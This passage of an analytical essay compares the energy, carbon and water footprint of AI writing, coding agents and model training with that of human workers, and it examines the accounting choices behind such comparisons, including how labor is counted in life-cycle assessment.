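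Most of those tokens are text the model has already processed. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze et al., 2026) analyzed ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Of almost a billion tokens, 94.8% were repeated context and less than 0.4% were new output. Anthropic stores intermediate results for the repeated text in a cache, so the model doesn't process it from scratch. But the chips must still read those results from memory for every token the model generates.

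The main uncertainty is how much energy this reading takes. EcoLogits, a widely used estimation tool, estimates the chips' energy from output alone and gives about 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) for the ten weeks. Vartziotis and colleagues added the energy used to read the cache and got about 250 kWh. Nobody has checked either method against a meter for such long contexts. The EcoLogits figure is probably too low because it leaves out the energy for reading, while Vartziotis and colleagues place their figure at or toward the high end of the plausible range.

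Two other users have published estimates from their own Claude Code logs. Couch put a median session at 41 Wh. In The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather estimated about 600 Wh for a median session in mid-2026, with a range of 250 to 1,200 Wh. Dividing each estimate by the number of tokens makes them easier to compare:

| Estimate | Work covered | Tokens | Electricity | Per million tokens |
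|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoLogits, as applied by Vartziotis and colleagues | Ten weeks | 0.99 billion | 10 kWh | 10 Wh |
| The Climate Brink | Eight weeks | 3.2 billion | 170 kWh | 53 Wh |
| Couch | One median session | 0.59 million | 41 Wh | 69 Wh |
| Vartziotis and colleagues, counting cache reads | Ten weeks | 0.99 billion | 250 kWh | 250 Wh |

Hausfather's sessions used about 15 times as much electricity as Couch's, mainly because they were bigger, with more than a hundred model calls instead of 24. The similar electricity use per token is weak evidence that the estimates are right, since Hausfather used Couch's method as one of three. Both also assumed that reading a cached token takes about a tenth of the energy of processing a new one, because Anthropic charges a tenth of the price.

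Token counts are an imperfect guide to energy use. *Long Live the Librarian!* (2026) compared three coding systems, and the one that used the fewest tokens used the most energy.

Researchers have measured complete agent tasks, but only with open models on their own machines. Luo and colleagues gave a mid-sized model 50 software problems from SWE-bench Verified. The average task used 0.83 kWh, excluding the data center's cooling. Their server drew about 1.4 kW, so each task occupied a whole server for about 35 minutes. A commercial service would share that server among many users. At the rate Luo and colleagues measured for busy chat serving, the same output would take about 13 Wh, but an agent would need more because its contexts are much longer than a chat's.

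At the other extreme, *AgentStop* (2026) reports about 3 Wh for a failed attempt at a task from the same set, using a small model on a laptop. That model solved only 18.8% of the tasks. A failed attempt at a web research question used about 0.35 Wh.

Only estimates of energy use exist for the commercial agents that most professionals use. According to The Climate Brink, Anthropic has published no energy figures per prompt or per token, and Altman's figure for ChatGPT doesn't cover agents.

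### Hardware and water

Making the hardware adds fairly little to the carbon footprint of a busy server on an average grid. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) estimates that manufacturing a server with four Nvidia H100 chips emits 2,056 kilograms of CO2e. The chips account for only 656 kilograms of this, though Nvidia's figure for them is incomplete. Spread over four years of continuous use, the 2,056 kilograms comes to about 15 grams per chip per hour, close to the 13 grams that *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) uses.

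For comparison, Oviedo and colleagues assume that a busy H100 server draws about 0.9 kilowatts per chip. On the average American grid, at 384 grams per kWh, running one chip emits about 340 grams an hour, so manufacturing adds about 4%. Manufacturing's share is larger if the chips often sit idle or the electricity is cleaner.

Mistral AI, a French developer, has published results from a full life-cycle assessment of one of its models, which two outside consultancies reviewed. Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) reports that a 400-token response emits 1.14 grams of CO2e, consumes 45 milliliters of water, and uses up minerals equivalent to 0.16 milligrams of antimony, the reference material for resource depletion. These figures include making the servers but not the user's device. Mistral had to approximate the impact of manufacturing its chips because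 no reliable inventory existed.

Google's figures for a median prompt are much lower, at 0.03 grams of CO2e and 0.26 milliliters of water. Part of the carbon gap comes from accounting, because Google subtracts the clean electricity it buys under contract, while Mistral uses the local grid's emissions. If Google also used grid emissions, its figure would be about 0.09 grams, which would reduce the gap from a factor of 38 to about 12. Differences in the models, the hardware and the length of the responses could explain the rest, but neither company has published enough detail to tell.

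The water gap is harder to explain. Google counts the water its data centers consume for cooling, but not the water power plants consume to generate their electricity. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* assumes 1.29 liters per kWh for electricity generation and none for cooling, because its data center recirculates its water. That data center's water use would be zero by Google's method.

Fernandez and colleagues say that published estimates differ by orders of magnitude partly because they account for power plants' water use differently. But including that water, at 1.29 liters per kWh, would raise Google's figure only to about 0.57 milliliters, still about one-eightieth of Mistral's.

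### Which electricity?

There are two ways to calculate the carbon emissions from a data center's electricity. Location-based accounting uses the average emissions of the grid that supplies the building. Market-based accounting uses the emissions of the electricity the company has contracted to buy, even if the power plant is elsewhere or generates at other times. For 2024, Google's location-based figure was 345 grams per kWh and its market-based figure was 94.

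Treating market-based emissions as a measure of energy use leads to mistakes. Google reported that, over the year to May 2025, energy per median prompt fell 33-fold and emissions from electricity fell 47-fold. The emissions figure also reflects cleaner electricity purchases and changes in where the work ran. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* wrongly gives 47-fold as the fall in energy.

The studies of writers and programmers apply grid averages to people's laptops and homes, so under the symmetry rule the AI figure should also be location-based. Otherwise, part of the AI's apparent advantage would come from its owner's electricity contracts.

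Location-based figures are usually averages, which suit an attributional assessment. A consequential assessment needs a marginal figure, the emissions from whichever power plants produce more because of the extra demand. A grid that runs mostly on hydropower but burns gas to meet new demand has low average emissions and high marginal emissions.

Marginal figures vary by region and hour, and Vartziotis and colleagues couldn't apply them because the logs don't record where Anthropic ran the model. Average figures also vary widely by location, from 35 grams per kWh in Sweden to 589 in Poland. Standard grid figures leave out electricity that data centers generate on site. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* reports that about 30% of planned American data center capacity is due to have its own generation, nearly three-quarters of it fueled by natural gas.

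### Two jobs

These figures are enough for a rough inventory of two jobs, a 500-word page and a multi-hour agent task. The inventory covers one run of each and leaves out training, failed attempts and the time people spend prompting and checking.

A 500-word page is about 670 tokens. The low value is for a model that writes the page without reasoning. The conversations measured by Chung and colleagues were about this long and used 0.05 Wh each on the chips, or roughly 0.1 Wh with the rest of the server and cooling included. The high value is for a large model that first reasons for thousands of tokens. The upper quartile in the simulation by Oviedo and colleagues is 7 Wh, or about 9 Wh with their allowance for spare capacity and networking.

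The agent task processes ten million tokens, about as many as Hausfather's median session. On a typical working day, Couch runs two or three agents at once for a few hours, which uses 430 to 650 Wh per agent, so a session of this size can reasonably represent several hours of one agent's work. The low value uses the EcoLogits rate of 10 Wh per million tokens, and the high value uses Vartziotis and colleagues' estimate of 250 Wh.

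The carbon estimates are location-based and use the American average of 384 grams per kWh. Hardware adds 15 grams per kWh in the low cases, based on the H100 figures, and 42 grams in the high cases, based on Google's non-electricity emissions per prompt. Water use is 1.29 liters per kWh in the low cases, which count only power plants, and about 2.4 liters in the high cases, which also count data center cooling at Google's average rate.

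| | Page, low | Page, high | Agent task, low | Agent task, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.1 Wh | 9 Wh | 100 Wh | 2,500 Wh |
| CO2e, including hardware | 0.04 g | 4 g | 40 g | 1,070 g |
| Water, excluding hardware | 0.1 mL | 22 mL | 130 mL | 6,000 mL |

Mistral's carbon figure, scaled up to 670 tokens, is about 1.9 grams, within the range for the page. Scaled the same way, its water figure is about 75 milliliters, more than three times the page's high value, so the water row may be much too low. The electricity grid matters most for the agent. On Sweden's grid, the agent's high value for carbon would fall from 1,070 grams to about 190, and more than half of those 190 grams would come from hardware.

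Both values for the page are well below the 15 grams that Ren and colleagues estimated for Llama. Only the high value exceeds the 2.6 grams that a 4-watt laptop emits over the 100 minutes their writer needs. The agent task emits as much as a 75-watt laptop does in 1 to 32 hours. Even the high value for the agent task is less than an American's footprint from all activities over 40 minutes.

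## How much of a worker's footprint belongs to an hour of work?

Estimates for an hour of human work vary even more than estimates for an AI agent. Better measurements would reduce this variation only slightly, because most of it comes from decisions about what to count. The narrowest estimates cover only the electricity for the worker's computer. Wider ones add the food that keeps the worker alive, or the office and the commute, and the widest include everything the worker consumes.

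Giampietro, Bukkens and Pimentel (1993), in *Labor Productivity*, reviewed how researchers had calculated the energy behind an hour of labor. Some counted only the food energy a person burns while working, either including or excluding what the body would burn at rest. Others added the food energy burned outside working hours, the food energy of the worker's dependents, or all the fuel and electricity that society uses. The results ranged from hundreds of kilocalories an hour to more than 100,000.

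Dividing all of a society's energy use by the hours its people work can give a figure near 100,000 kilocalories per working hour, far more than anyone burns in an hour at a desk. Giampietro and colleagues put American energy use at about 230,000 kilocalories per person per day. If half the population works 1,800 hours a year, that comes to about 93,000 kilocalories per working hour.

The choice of what to count can also decide whether a person or a machine comes out ahead. In one comparison, tilling a hectare of soil took 107 megajoules of applied power by hand and 537 with a 50-horsepower tractor, so by that measure the person was five times as efficient. Counting the energy needed to supply that power reversed the result: the person used 10.7 gigajoules and the tractor 4.1. A tractor burns fuel only while it runs, whereas almost 80% of a population's metabolic energy goes to activities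 other than work.

### Joules per word

*More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) compares the energy that people and language models use per word, counting only the brain's energy on the human side. It divides the brain's power, about 20 watts, by a speaking rate of about 200 words a minute to get 6 joules per word. For the AI side, it uses public measurements of energy per token for 12 language models on Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips, and assumes two tokens per word. The models used less energy per word than the brain.

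AI models use energy efficiently only when a chip handles many requests together, whereas a brain is efficient without such batching. Olin-Ammentorp approximates the energy per token as (*mb* + *k*) / *b*, where *b* is the number of requests in the batch, *k* is the fixed energy for moving the model's data through memory, and *m* is the extra energy for each request. With only one request in the batch, all of *k* counts toward that request.

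Choosing speech as the task matters even more. At the 300 words an hour assumed in the writing studies, the same 20-watt brain uses 240 joules per word, 40 times as much as in conversation. A 500-word page takes about 33 watt-hours of brain energy to write, but only 0.8 to say aloud. Current models use roughly 0.1 to 9 watt-hours for a page of that length, a range that includes the figure for speaking but is well below the one for writing.

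Olin-Ammentorp counts everything the brain does, including sight, hearing and regulating the body, arguing that these processes aren't optional. The same reasoning would include the heart and lungs. The whole body uses about 100 watts, or 30 joules per spoken word, and growing, shipping and cooking the food would add more. Counting only the energy use caused by the task itself would give almost nothing, because the person eats whether or not there is a page to write. Joules per word are useful for comparing brains and chips as processors, which is the paper's purpose, but they are a poor measure of the resources needed to have someone do a job.

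### The office and the commute

There is more reason to count a workplace as part of the work than to count a worker's breakfast, because the workplace exists for the work. In the invoice study by Gosmar and Zenezini, the office accounted for about 440 grams of CO2e an hour.

Commuting can easily emit more than the office does. Suppose a worker drives 20 miles a day in a car that emits 400 grams a mile. That is 8 kilograms a day, or 1 kilogram for each of eight working hours. With the office, the total is about 1.4 kilograms an hour, close to the 1.7 kilograms that an average American emits per hour from all activities. A colleague who works from home avoids both sources, though the home may need more heating during the day. Two people doing identical work for the same employer can therefore have very different footprints, even under this fairly narrow rule.

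### Dividing 15 tons

The widest boundary includes all of a person's consumption, and the hourly footprint then depends on how many hours the analyst spreads it over. The 1.7-kilogram figure spreads the average American's annual emissions of 15 metric tons over all 8,760 hours in the year. Spreading the same emissions over waking hours, at 16 a day, gives about 2.6 kilograms an hour, and spreading them over 1,800 working hours gives about 8.3.

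The table below applies these boundaries to a 500-word page that takes a writer 100 minutes. The last column divides each result by 4 grams, the high estimate for an AI's page. It leaves out the time someone spends prompting the AI and checking its work.

| What the analyst charges to the work | Per hour | Per page | Human-to-AI ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity for a 4-watt laptop | 1.6 g | 2.6 g | 0.7 |
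| Electricity for a 75-watt laptop | 29 g | 49 g | 12 |
| Office | 440 g | 730 g | 180 |
| Office and the 20-mile drive | 1,400 g | 2,400 g | 600 |
| All consumption, spread over all hours | 1,700 g | 2,900 g | 710 |
| All consumption, spread over waking hours | 2,600 g | 4,300 g | 1,100 |
| All consumption, spread over working hours | 8,300 g | 13,900 g | 3,500 |
| The same, plus one dependent | 16,700 g | 27,800 g | 6,900 |

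The ratio changes by a factor of about 10,000 from the top row to the bottom, although the writer's speed and the AI stay the same. The AI's page has the smaller footprint in every row but the first. Once the office is counted, including vacations doesn't change which footprint is smaller for a short page. But the size of the ratio, which people usually quote, depends almost entirely on which row is used.

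In a smaller example from Ren and colleagues, the carbon ratio rises from 53 to about 177 when they assign the American writer a share of all the country's emissions instead of only those from power plants.

Each way of dividing the 15 tons depends on an assumption about the purpose of time outside work. Dividing them over all hours treats an hour of work as an average hour of life, so most emissions from sleeping are still assigned to sleep, but work also gets a share of the emissions from last summer's flight. Dividing them over waking hours assumes that people sleep in order to be awake, which is reasonable enough, but people do a lot besides work while awake.

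Dividing a worker's annual footprint by working hours alone assumes that evenings, weekends and vacations all serve the job. If someone cuts back from 1,800 hours a year to 900 and otherwise lives the same way, the footprint of each hour of work rises from 8.3 kilograms to 16.7. If a retired person took on one hour of paid work a year, that hour would carry their entire annual footprint of 15 tons, which can't be the employer's fair share.

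### What energy analysts did about labor

The same question came up in energy analysis, a field that grew quickly in the 1970s and aimed to calculate all the energy needed to supply a product. According to Slesser's *Energy Analysis* (1978), by early 1974 people were publishing energy figures with no consistent basis for calculating them. The International Federation of Institutes of Advanced Study (IFIAS) then brought 24 people from nine countries to Sweden to agree on conventions, which most of the field adopted.

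Slesser describes the usual rule for labor as common procedure, without crediting it specifically to the IFIAS workshop. Let *y* be the energy requirement of a product before any adjustment for labor, *z* the number of worker-years it takes, and *w* the energy that supports one worker and family for a year. *G* is the nation's total energy use and *n* its number of workers. Then:

energy requirement = *y* + *z* × *w* − *z* × *G* / *n*

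The second term adds the energy that supports the workers. The third subtracts the national average for the same number of workers, because all the energy entering the economy ends up in goods and services for consumers, who also supply the labor. Analysts normally assumed that the two terms were equal and canceled, which left *y*. Labor then added nothing, so analysts didn't have to work out how workers lived.

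Suppose a product has a *y* of 1,000 gigajoules and takes two worker-years, and the national average is 200 gigajoules per worker. If these workers use the average amount, the full formula gives 1,000 + 400 − 400, or 1,000. If they are well paid and use 250 gigajoules each, it gives 1,000 + 500 − 400, or 1,100, and the usual shortcut misses the extra 100. For badly paid workers, the shortcut's figure is too high. Slesser acknowledged this error and noted that nobody had yet studied its size, though energy use was known to rise nonlinearly with income.

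This convention would remove nearly all of the human footprint from the writing studies. For a writer with average consumption, it would count only the laptop, the office and other direct inputs. Counting the writer's entire footprint for the 50 or 100 minutes spent on a page therefore departs from how energy analysts usually worked, although some of them had argued for something similar.

### Households as an industry

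In *Toward a sustainable and desirable future*, the ecological economist Robert Costanza recalls arguing that labor is an intermediate product, like steel, because producing it takes other goods. Economists usually treat labor as a primary input, something that enters production from outside.

Bruce Hannon and Robert Herendeen at the University of Illinois had built energy models from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other industry. The standard tables treat households as the final buyers. Costanza treated them as another industry, one that buys consumer goods and sells labor. Herendeen challenged the results, and the two then worked through part of their disagreement together. *Embodied Energy and Economic Value in the United States Economy* (Costanza and Herendeen, 1984) covered 87 sectors, including households and government, for 1963, 1967 and 1972.

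The calculation uses an energy balance for each sector, in which the energy the sector takes in directly plus the energy embodied in its purchases must equal the energy embodied in its sales. Households' purchases are consumer spending and the government services they pay for through taxes. Their sales are labor, valued at what employers pay for it, and household investment, which includes human capital. In 1972, labor made up about 63% of the household sector's output, and investment made up the rest. With 87 balances and 87 unknown energy intensities, a computer can solve for all the intensities at once.

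The solution for 1972 gives households an energy intensity of about 70,000 British thermal units (roughly 20 kilowatt-hours) per dollar. An hour of work paid at $4 therefore accounted for about 80 kilowatt-hours, and an hour paid at $5 for about 100, regardless of the work done.

Moving households inside the economy also changes what counts as the economy's final product. Household consumption, which makes up most of the final product in a normal account, becomes an input to labor. The final product is then only investment, changes in inventories and net exports, which together came to between 63% and 75% of the value of gross national product once household and government investment were included. Costanza and Herendeen note that in an economy with no growth and no net exports, the final product would be only the investment that replaces what wears out.

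Critics raised two technical objections. The first was double counting, which Costanza had answered in an earlier paper. The core of the answer is that energy that goes into labor no longer appears in the balance as final consumption. The second was that the method forces its own result. Costanza was asking a separate question, whether embodied energy tracks prices, and found that it does once labor is included. Herendeen had objected that wages make up 30% to 50% of costs in nearly every industry, so including labor everywhere would push all the energy intensities toward a common value.

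Costanza and Herendeen tested this on a small made-up economy with three ordinary sectors and a labor sector, combining four patterns of labor use with five of energy use. Adding labor widened the spread of intensities in two of the 20 combinations, so they rejected the claim that it always narrows the spread. But it did narrow the spread in 17 combinations and left it unchanged in one, so Herendeen's intuition was usually right. The more of a worker's consumption an analyst charges to labor in proportion to pay, the closer a product's footprint gets to its wage bill multiplied by a constant.

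### The same total, divided differently

Rocco proposed a milder version for Italy in *Accounting for human labour in LCA*. It also treats labor as the product of a new sector, but it gives that sector only a share of household consumption, equal to the hours Italians work divided by the hours the whole population lives, including children and retired people. This extends the rule of dividing an average person's footprint by 8,760 to a whole economy. If half of a population works 1,800 hours a year each, work takes up about a tenth of all hours lived, so the labor sector gets about a tenth of consumption.

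Attributing some household consumption to work doesn't change a country's total emissions, so adding it to the footprints of products counts some emissions more than once. Suppose a country emits 100 million tons, all from making things for households, and an analyst attributes a tenth of household consumption to work. Adding those 10 million tons to the products' footprints brings their sum to 110 million. The things workers buy now include the footprint of labor too, which adds another million tons, then a tenth of a million, and so on, until the sum reaches about 111 million.

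The remedy is to stop counting that tenth as final consumption. If *e* is the original footprint per dollar of goods and *s* is the share of consumption charged to work, the new footprint per dollar is *e* / (1 − *s*). Households' final consumption shrinks to 1 − *s* of what it was, which cancels the increase. With *s* at 10%, the footprint per dollar rises 11%, final consumption falls 10%, and the total is 100 million tons again.

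In Rocco's model, the non-renewable energy behind Italy's output in 2010 was 90,892 thousand tons of oil equivalent both with and without labor. Rocco treats this as a check on the arithmetic. The equality follows from the method, so it is no evidence that labor has a small footprint. What changes is how the total divides among 15 sectors:

| Sector | Change in energy per euro of output | Change in the sector's total |
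|---|---|---|
| Education | +30.5% | +25.1% |
| Finance | +11.2% | +7.2% |
| Public administration | +10.0% | +6.9% |
| Manufacturing | +1.0% | −0.7% |
| Energy supply | +0.1% | −1.1% |
| Mining and quarrying | 0.0% | −10.9% |

Life-cycle analysts had long assumed that labor was negligible for most products, though Rocco points out that nobody had proved it. These figures suggest the assumption holds for steel or electricity but not for a school. Rocco and Colombo (2016), in *Internalization of human labor in embodied energy analysis*, applied the same kind of model to the same economy and found the same order of sectors but larger increases per unit: under 5% for mining and energy, 5% to 15% for manufacturing, and 15% to 70% for services.

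Counting labor adds little to the footprint of a data center, whose inputs are mostly electricity and manufactured equipment, and more to services such as writing and teaching. Counting it consistently therefore favors AI, but it raises footprints by tens of percent in these models, compared with factors of tens or hundreds in the writing studies. Much of the gap comes from what is counted before labor is added. A school's or bank's footprint already includes buildings, heating, computers and suppliers, while the writing studies add a person's whole footprint to that of a laptop.

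Rocco and Colombo compared washing dishes by hand and by machine in Italy. They found that including labor raises the embodied energy of hand washing by 62% and of machine washing by 35%. The machine's figure presumably rises because people have to build, deliver and load it. Including labor therefore raises the energy of hand washing relative to machine washing by 20% (1.62 / 1.35 = 1.2). This would reverse the ranking only if hand washing used between 83% and 100% as much energy as the machine before labor was included.

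### Renting part of a life

Ren and colleagues defend the wide boundary on the grounds that a company that hires someone is "renting a portion of that person's life", typically 40 hours a week. They therefore count everything the person emits in that time, from commuting to staying alive, as part of the labor's footprint. A salary supports a worker's life, not just the calories burned while typing, and they argue that environmental accounts should be equally broad. Otherwise, they say, corporations can push environmental burdens onto others by counting only what is specific to the task.

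This argument is partly right. Counting only a few watts of laptop power for human work leaves out the office, the commute and lunch, all of which the work requires. But the two halves of the argument support different numbers. If the employer rents 40 hours, it should be responsible for what happens in those hours, which excludes the family vacation and most home heating. If the salary supports the worker's whole life, a sole employer should be responsible for all 15 tons, or 8.3 kilograms per hour worked. Ren and colleagues instead average over all hours of the year, which neither half supports.

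The main objection to counting workers' consumption as part of their work is that consumption is the purpose of the economy. Rocco notes that standard input-output accounts define household consumption as the economy's useful product. When a writer flies to Florida, the flight's emissions already belong to the writer as the final consumer. Assigning part of those emissions to a publisher's books as well would count that part twice, once for the writer and again for the people who buy the books.

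Life-cycle assessment doesn't settle which view is right. In *On the boundary between economy and environment in life cycle assessment*, Weidema, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) conclude that the field has no consensus on where a product's system ends and its environment begins. Stefan Pauliuk, who criticized the first writing study, is a co-author. They use a definition of the environment that includes humans, as something for an assessment to protect. But they also list household consumption, like production, as an economic activity, so a person can be part of the environment, the economy or both.

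Double counting is a weaker objection than it first appears, though. It does no harm when comparing one page with another, because nobody is adding the pages up. The Italian model also shows that an analyst can charge 1.7 kilograms to an hour of work without counting anything twice, if households' accounts shrink by the same amount and the rule applies to everyone's work, including that of the technicians at the data center and the power plant. The writing studies meet neither condition. Leaving out the technicians probably makes little difference, judging by how little labor adds to the footprints of energy and manufacturing in Italy.

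It matters more that household emissions don't fall to match the claimed saving, because people use the ratios to predict society's emissions. Someone who multiplies a saving of 1,400 grams a page by millions of pages is subtracting emissions already counted under flights, housing and food. Those emissions continue for as long as the writers keep flying, heating their homes and eating, which depends on what happens to them when AI writes the pages.

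### A pay rise makes the page dirtier

A simple test of the whole-life rule is to change a worker's pay but not the work. Suppose a writer gets a raise, moves to a bigger house and flies more often, and the writer's annual footprint grows from 15 tons to 18. A page still takes 50 minutes on the same laptop and contains the same words. Under the whole-life rule, the page's footprint rises 20%, from about 1,400 grams to 1,700, and would fall again if a pay cut reversed those lifestyle changes.

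In Luxembourg, the emissions behind household purchases follow the same gradient across occupations, at 0.41 kilograms of CO2e per hour of labor for a manual worker, 0.46 for a technician and 0.52 for a qualified worker. The qualified worker's figure is 27% higher than the manual worker's because of what the household buys, regardless of what either does at work. All three are well below the American figure of 1.7 kilograms, perhaps partly because household spending leaves out much of what governments and investors buy. Even so, when labor was included in the footprints of ten farm and industrial products, it accounted for up to 16% of fossil resource depletion.

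The effect is much larger across countries. Based on figures from Tomlinson and colleagues, a publisher who moved the work from Ohio to Kerala could report an 87% cut in emissions, even if the writer in Ohio went on living as before. The Indian writer's work appears cleaner because the writer is poorer, and it would appear less clean after each raise. Replacing an American with AI also appears to save about eight times as much in emissions as replacing an Indian who does the same job equally fast. A human-to-AI ratio calculated this way depends as much on the worker's standard of living as on the AI's efficiency.

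The methods differ in how badly they fail this test. Costanza's fails worst because it assigns a footprint to labor in proportion to pay, so a 20% raise increases an hour's footprint by exactly 20%. The older energy convention normally ignores pay, but Slesser's correction brings it back in. Rocco's version assigns the same footprint to every hour worked in Italy, whether by a surgeon or a cleaner. This averaging avoids the problem within a country but not between countries.

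Identical products can have different footprints, as a defender of the whole-life rule could point out. A ton of steel made with coal is dirtier than the same steel made with hydropower. But the mill burns coal to make steel, whereas the writer doesn't fly to Florida to write the page. The flight is closer to being the reason for doing the work. A raise can increase emissions by paying for more flights, but if the money went to someone else, they would spend it on something too.

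The pay test therefore gives a rough way to divide a worker's consumption. Consumption that grows with salary while the work stays the same is hard to count as an input to that work. This excludes vacations and larger houses, but keeps the desk, the heated office, the commute, and the basic food and shelter that every worker needs at any salary. The resulting boundary is close to the one Pauliuk proposed. It is not exact, since a low-income worker may need a second car to reach the job while a high-income worker may not. For an American office worker who drives to work, the footprint within this boundary would still be a kilogram or more an hour, mostly from the car.

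## Should training a model be weighed against raising a person?

An hourly footprint for an adult worker leaves out the years it took parents and teachers to raise that person to the point of being able to do the job. Similarly, a developer used months and a lot of electricity to train a model before it could write a page. Sam Altman made this comparison in New Delhi on February 20, 2026, in an interview hosted by The Indian Express. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (2026), the interviewer had mentioned claims that one ChatGPT query uses as much energy as charging a smartphone several times.

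Altman replied that it is unfair to compare the energy for training a model with the energy a person uses to answer one question. "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human," he said, citing 20 years of life and food and the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived.

Kritik Bakis' *Sam Altman Is Losing His Grip on Humanity* (2026), a repost of an essay by Matteo Wong of The Atlantic, quotes the rest of Altman's answer. He said the fair comparison is between the energy ChatGPT needs to answer a question "once its model is trained" and the energy a person needs to answer it. On that basis, he thought AI had probably caught up. This comparison leaves out both training and upbringing. Altman gave no figures for either and did not conclude that raising a person takes more energy than training a model.

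Landymore's *Sam Altman Fumes That It Takes Longer to Train a Human* and Tom's Hardware's *AI energy efficiency comparisons ‘unfair’ bleats Sam Altman* (2026) both wrongly linked the energy of upbringing and evolution to Altman's claim about AI catching up with humans. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage* (2026) reported the claim correctly.

Whether AI has caught up in Altman's sense depends on how long the person has to think. A short chat prompt uses about 0.3 Wh, as much as a brain uses in 54 seconds or a whole body uses in 11 seconds. A person who knows the answer at once uses less energy than the chatbot, as Wong argued for simple questions, but a person who has to think for ten minutes uses more.

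Most critics objected to the comparison itself. Sridhar Vembu, chief scientist at the software company Zoho, did not want technology equated with human beings. Gizmodo reported that people on social media called Altman's remark "dystopian" and "antihuman." Wong wrote that comparing a child's upbringing to product development showed that the industry is out of touch with what it means to be human, since what Altman called training is simply living a life. Landymore added that the food and fuel people consume at least keep civilization going, and asked why AI companies don't disclose their energy use if their products are so efficient.

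### Dividing training by its uses

Tomlinson and colleagues estimated that training adds 1.84 grams of CO2e to each ChatGPT query, based on spreading the 552 tons emitted in training GPT-3 over 300 million queries. By their estimate, the training run used 1,287 megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity, or about 4.3 Wh per query.

The programming study by Jahangirova and colleagues also included training. In *Comparative Analysis of Carbon Footprint in Manual vs. LLM-Assisted Code Development*, which describes the same experiment, Cheung, Kaul and colleagues (2025) divided 50 gigawatt-hours (GWh) for training GPT-4 by 5.68 billion queries to get 8.8 Wh per query. Their training figure is 39 times that of GPT-3, but they spread it over 19 times as many queries, so their result per query is only about twice as high.

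The 300 million queries and the 5.68 billion are both estimates, the second of GPT-4's lifetime use. A billion people would exceed that lifetime total by asking a model six questions each.

In Cheung and colleagues' programming comparison, training made up 80% of the electricity assigned to each GPT-4 query. Without it, the AI-assisted approach would have emitted about 7 times as much as the manual one instead of 33 times. They counted GPT-4's training but not the programmer's education.

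Dividing the resources used in training by the number of queries also assigns the same share to a one-line question as to an afternoon of coding by an agent. Dividing by tokens would assign more to the coding.

### Failed runs and experiments

Both of those training figures also leave out most of the work of developing a model. The study of the speech model Moshi shows where the computing goes. López-Rauhut and colleagues had logs of 3,534 training runs over nine months, plus totals for the text model inside Moshi:

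| Stage of Moshi's development | Share of computing |
|---|---|
| Design and tuning, including abandoned directions | 71% |
| Tests of individual design choices, and safety studies | 11% |
| Failed runs | 10% |
| Debugging | 3.9% |
| Final training | Under 4% |

About 42% of the logged runs for Moshi failed, but the developers stopped most of them early. The whole project used 5 GWh, nearly four times as much energy as GPT-3's training run, although Moshi has only 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and GPT-3 has 175 billion.

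The amount of computing needed beyond the final training run depends on how new the model's design is. Moshi's fairly standard text model took about 6.5 times as much computing in total as its final training run, while its main speech model took about 40 times as much. López-Rauhut and colleagues warn against applying their figures to other projects.

Olmo 3, a family of open text models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, is closer to a current chatbot. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* reports that the final runs used about 1.9 GWh and the whole project 12.3 GWh, including the generation of artificial training data. Excluding the computing used to generate that data, experiments and failed runs took 82% of the total, up from about half in the same team's earlier work. The share grew because modern training has more stages, and developers experiment with each one.

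Teaching a model to reason is one of the energy-intensive stages of training. The larger Olmo 3 reasoning model used 17 times as much energy in its last stages of training as the version that answers directly. The reasoning model learned by writing many practice answers, averaging more than 10,000 tokens each, and generating them took 87% of the energy it used in those stages.

Developers of the largest commercial models rarely report such costs, so any figure for these models is an extrapolation. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* cites an estimate by Epoch AI that final training runs account for 10% to 23% of spending on research computing at three major AI companies. If GPT-4's 50 GWh covered only its final run and the same shares applied, its full development would have taken between 220 and 500 GWh. The shares are for whole companies rather than one model, and newer models may well have needed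 more energy.

If training a model takes 500 GWh, it adds 5 Wh to each use over 100 billion uses, far more than running a short prompt takes. Over a trillion uses, it adds 0.5 Wh to each.

### Twenty years in kilowatt-hours

The human calculation works the same way. Someone who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day for 20 years takes in about 17 MWh of food energy. Spread over a career of 72,000 hours (40 years at 1,800 hours a year), that is about 0.24 kWh for each hour of work. A 500-word page that takes 100 minutes to write would account for about 0.4 kWh of that energy.

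Food is a small part of the energy a child uses. Ren and colleagues put American primary energy use at 88,200 kWh per person per year, which comes to about 1,760 MWh over 20 years, a hundred times the food figure. Raising one American therefore appears to take more energy than training GPT-3, which took 1,287 MWh.

But the three figures measure different things. The 17 MWh is the energy in a person's food, without the fuel for growing, shipping and cooking it. The 1,760 MWh for an American upbringing is primary energy, which includes waste heat, while the 1,287 MWh for training GPT-3 is electricity. If generating one unit of electricity takes three units of fuel, training GPT-3 took about 3,900 MWh of primary energy, more than twice as much as the upbringing. Household electricity alone, at 4,437 kWh per person per year, comes to about 89 MWh over a 20-year upbringing, and training GPT-3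 used more than 14 times that.

Carbon figures avoid this problem because they already account for the fuel. An average American emits 15 tons a year, or 300 tons over 20 years. The table below shows how many American upbringings each of four training figures equals. For primary energy, it uses the Moshi study's own figure and the three-to-one conversion for the other models. For GPT-4's carbon, it uses the American grid average.

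| Model | What the figure covers | Electricity | Upbringings, by primary energy | Upbringings, by carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Training run | 1.3 GWh | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Moshi | Whole project | 5 GWh | 11 | 1.1 |
| Olmo 3 | Whole project | 12.3 GWh | 21 | 14 |
| GPT-4 | Training | 50 GWh | 85 | 64 |

Moshi does much better on carbon than on energy because its developers trained it in Paris, where most electricity is nuclear. At the upper estimate of 500 GWh, GPT-4's full development would have emitted about 190,000 tons of CO2 on the American grid, as much as raising 640 Americans.

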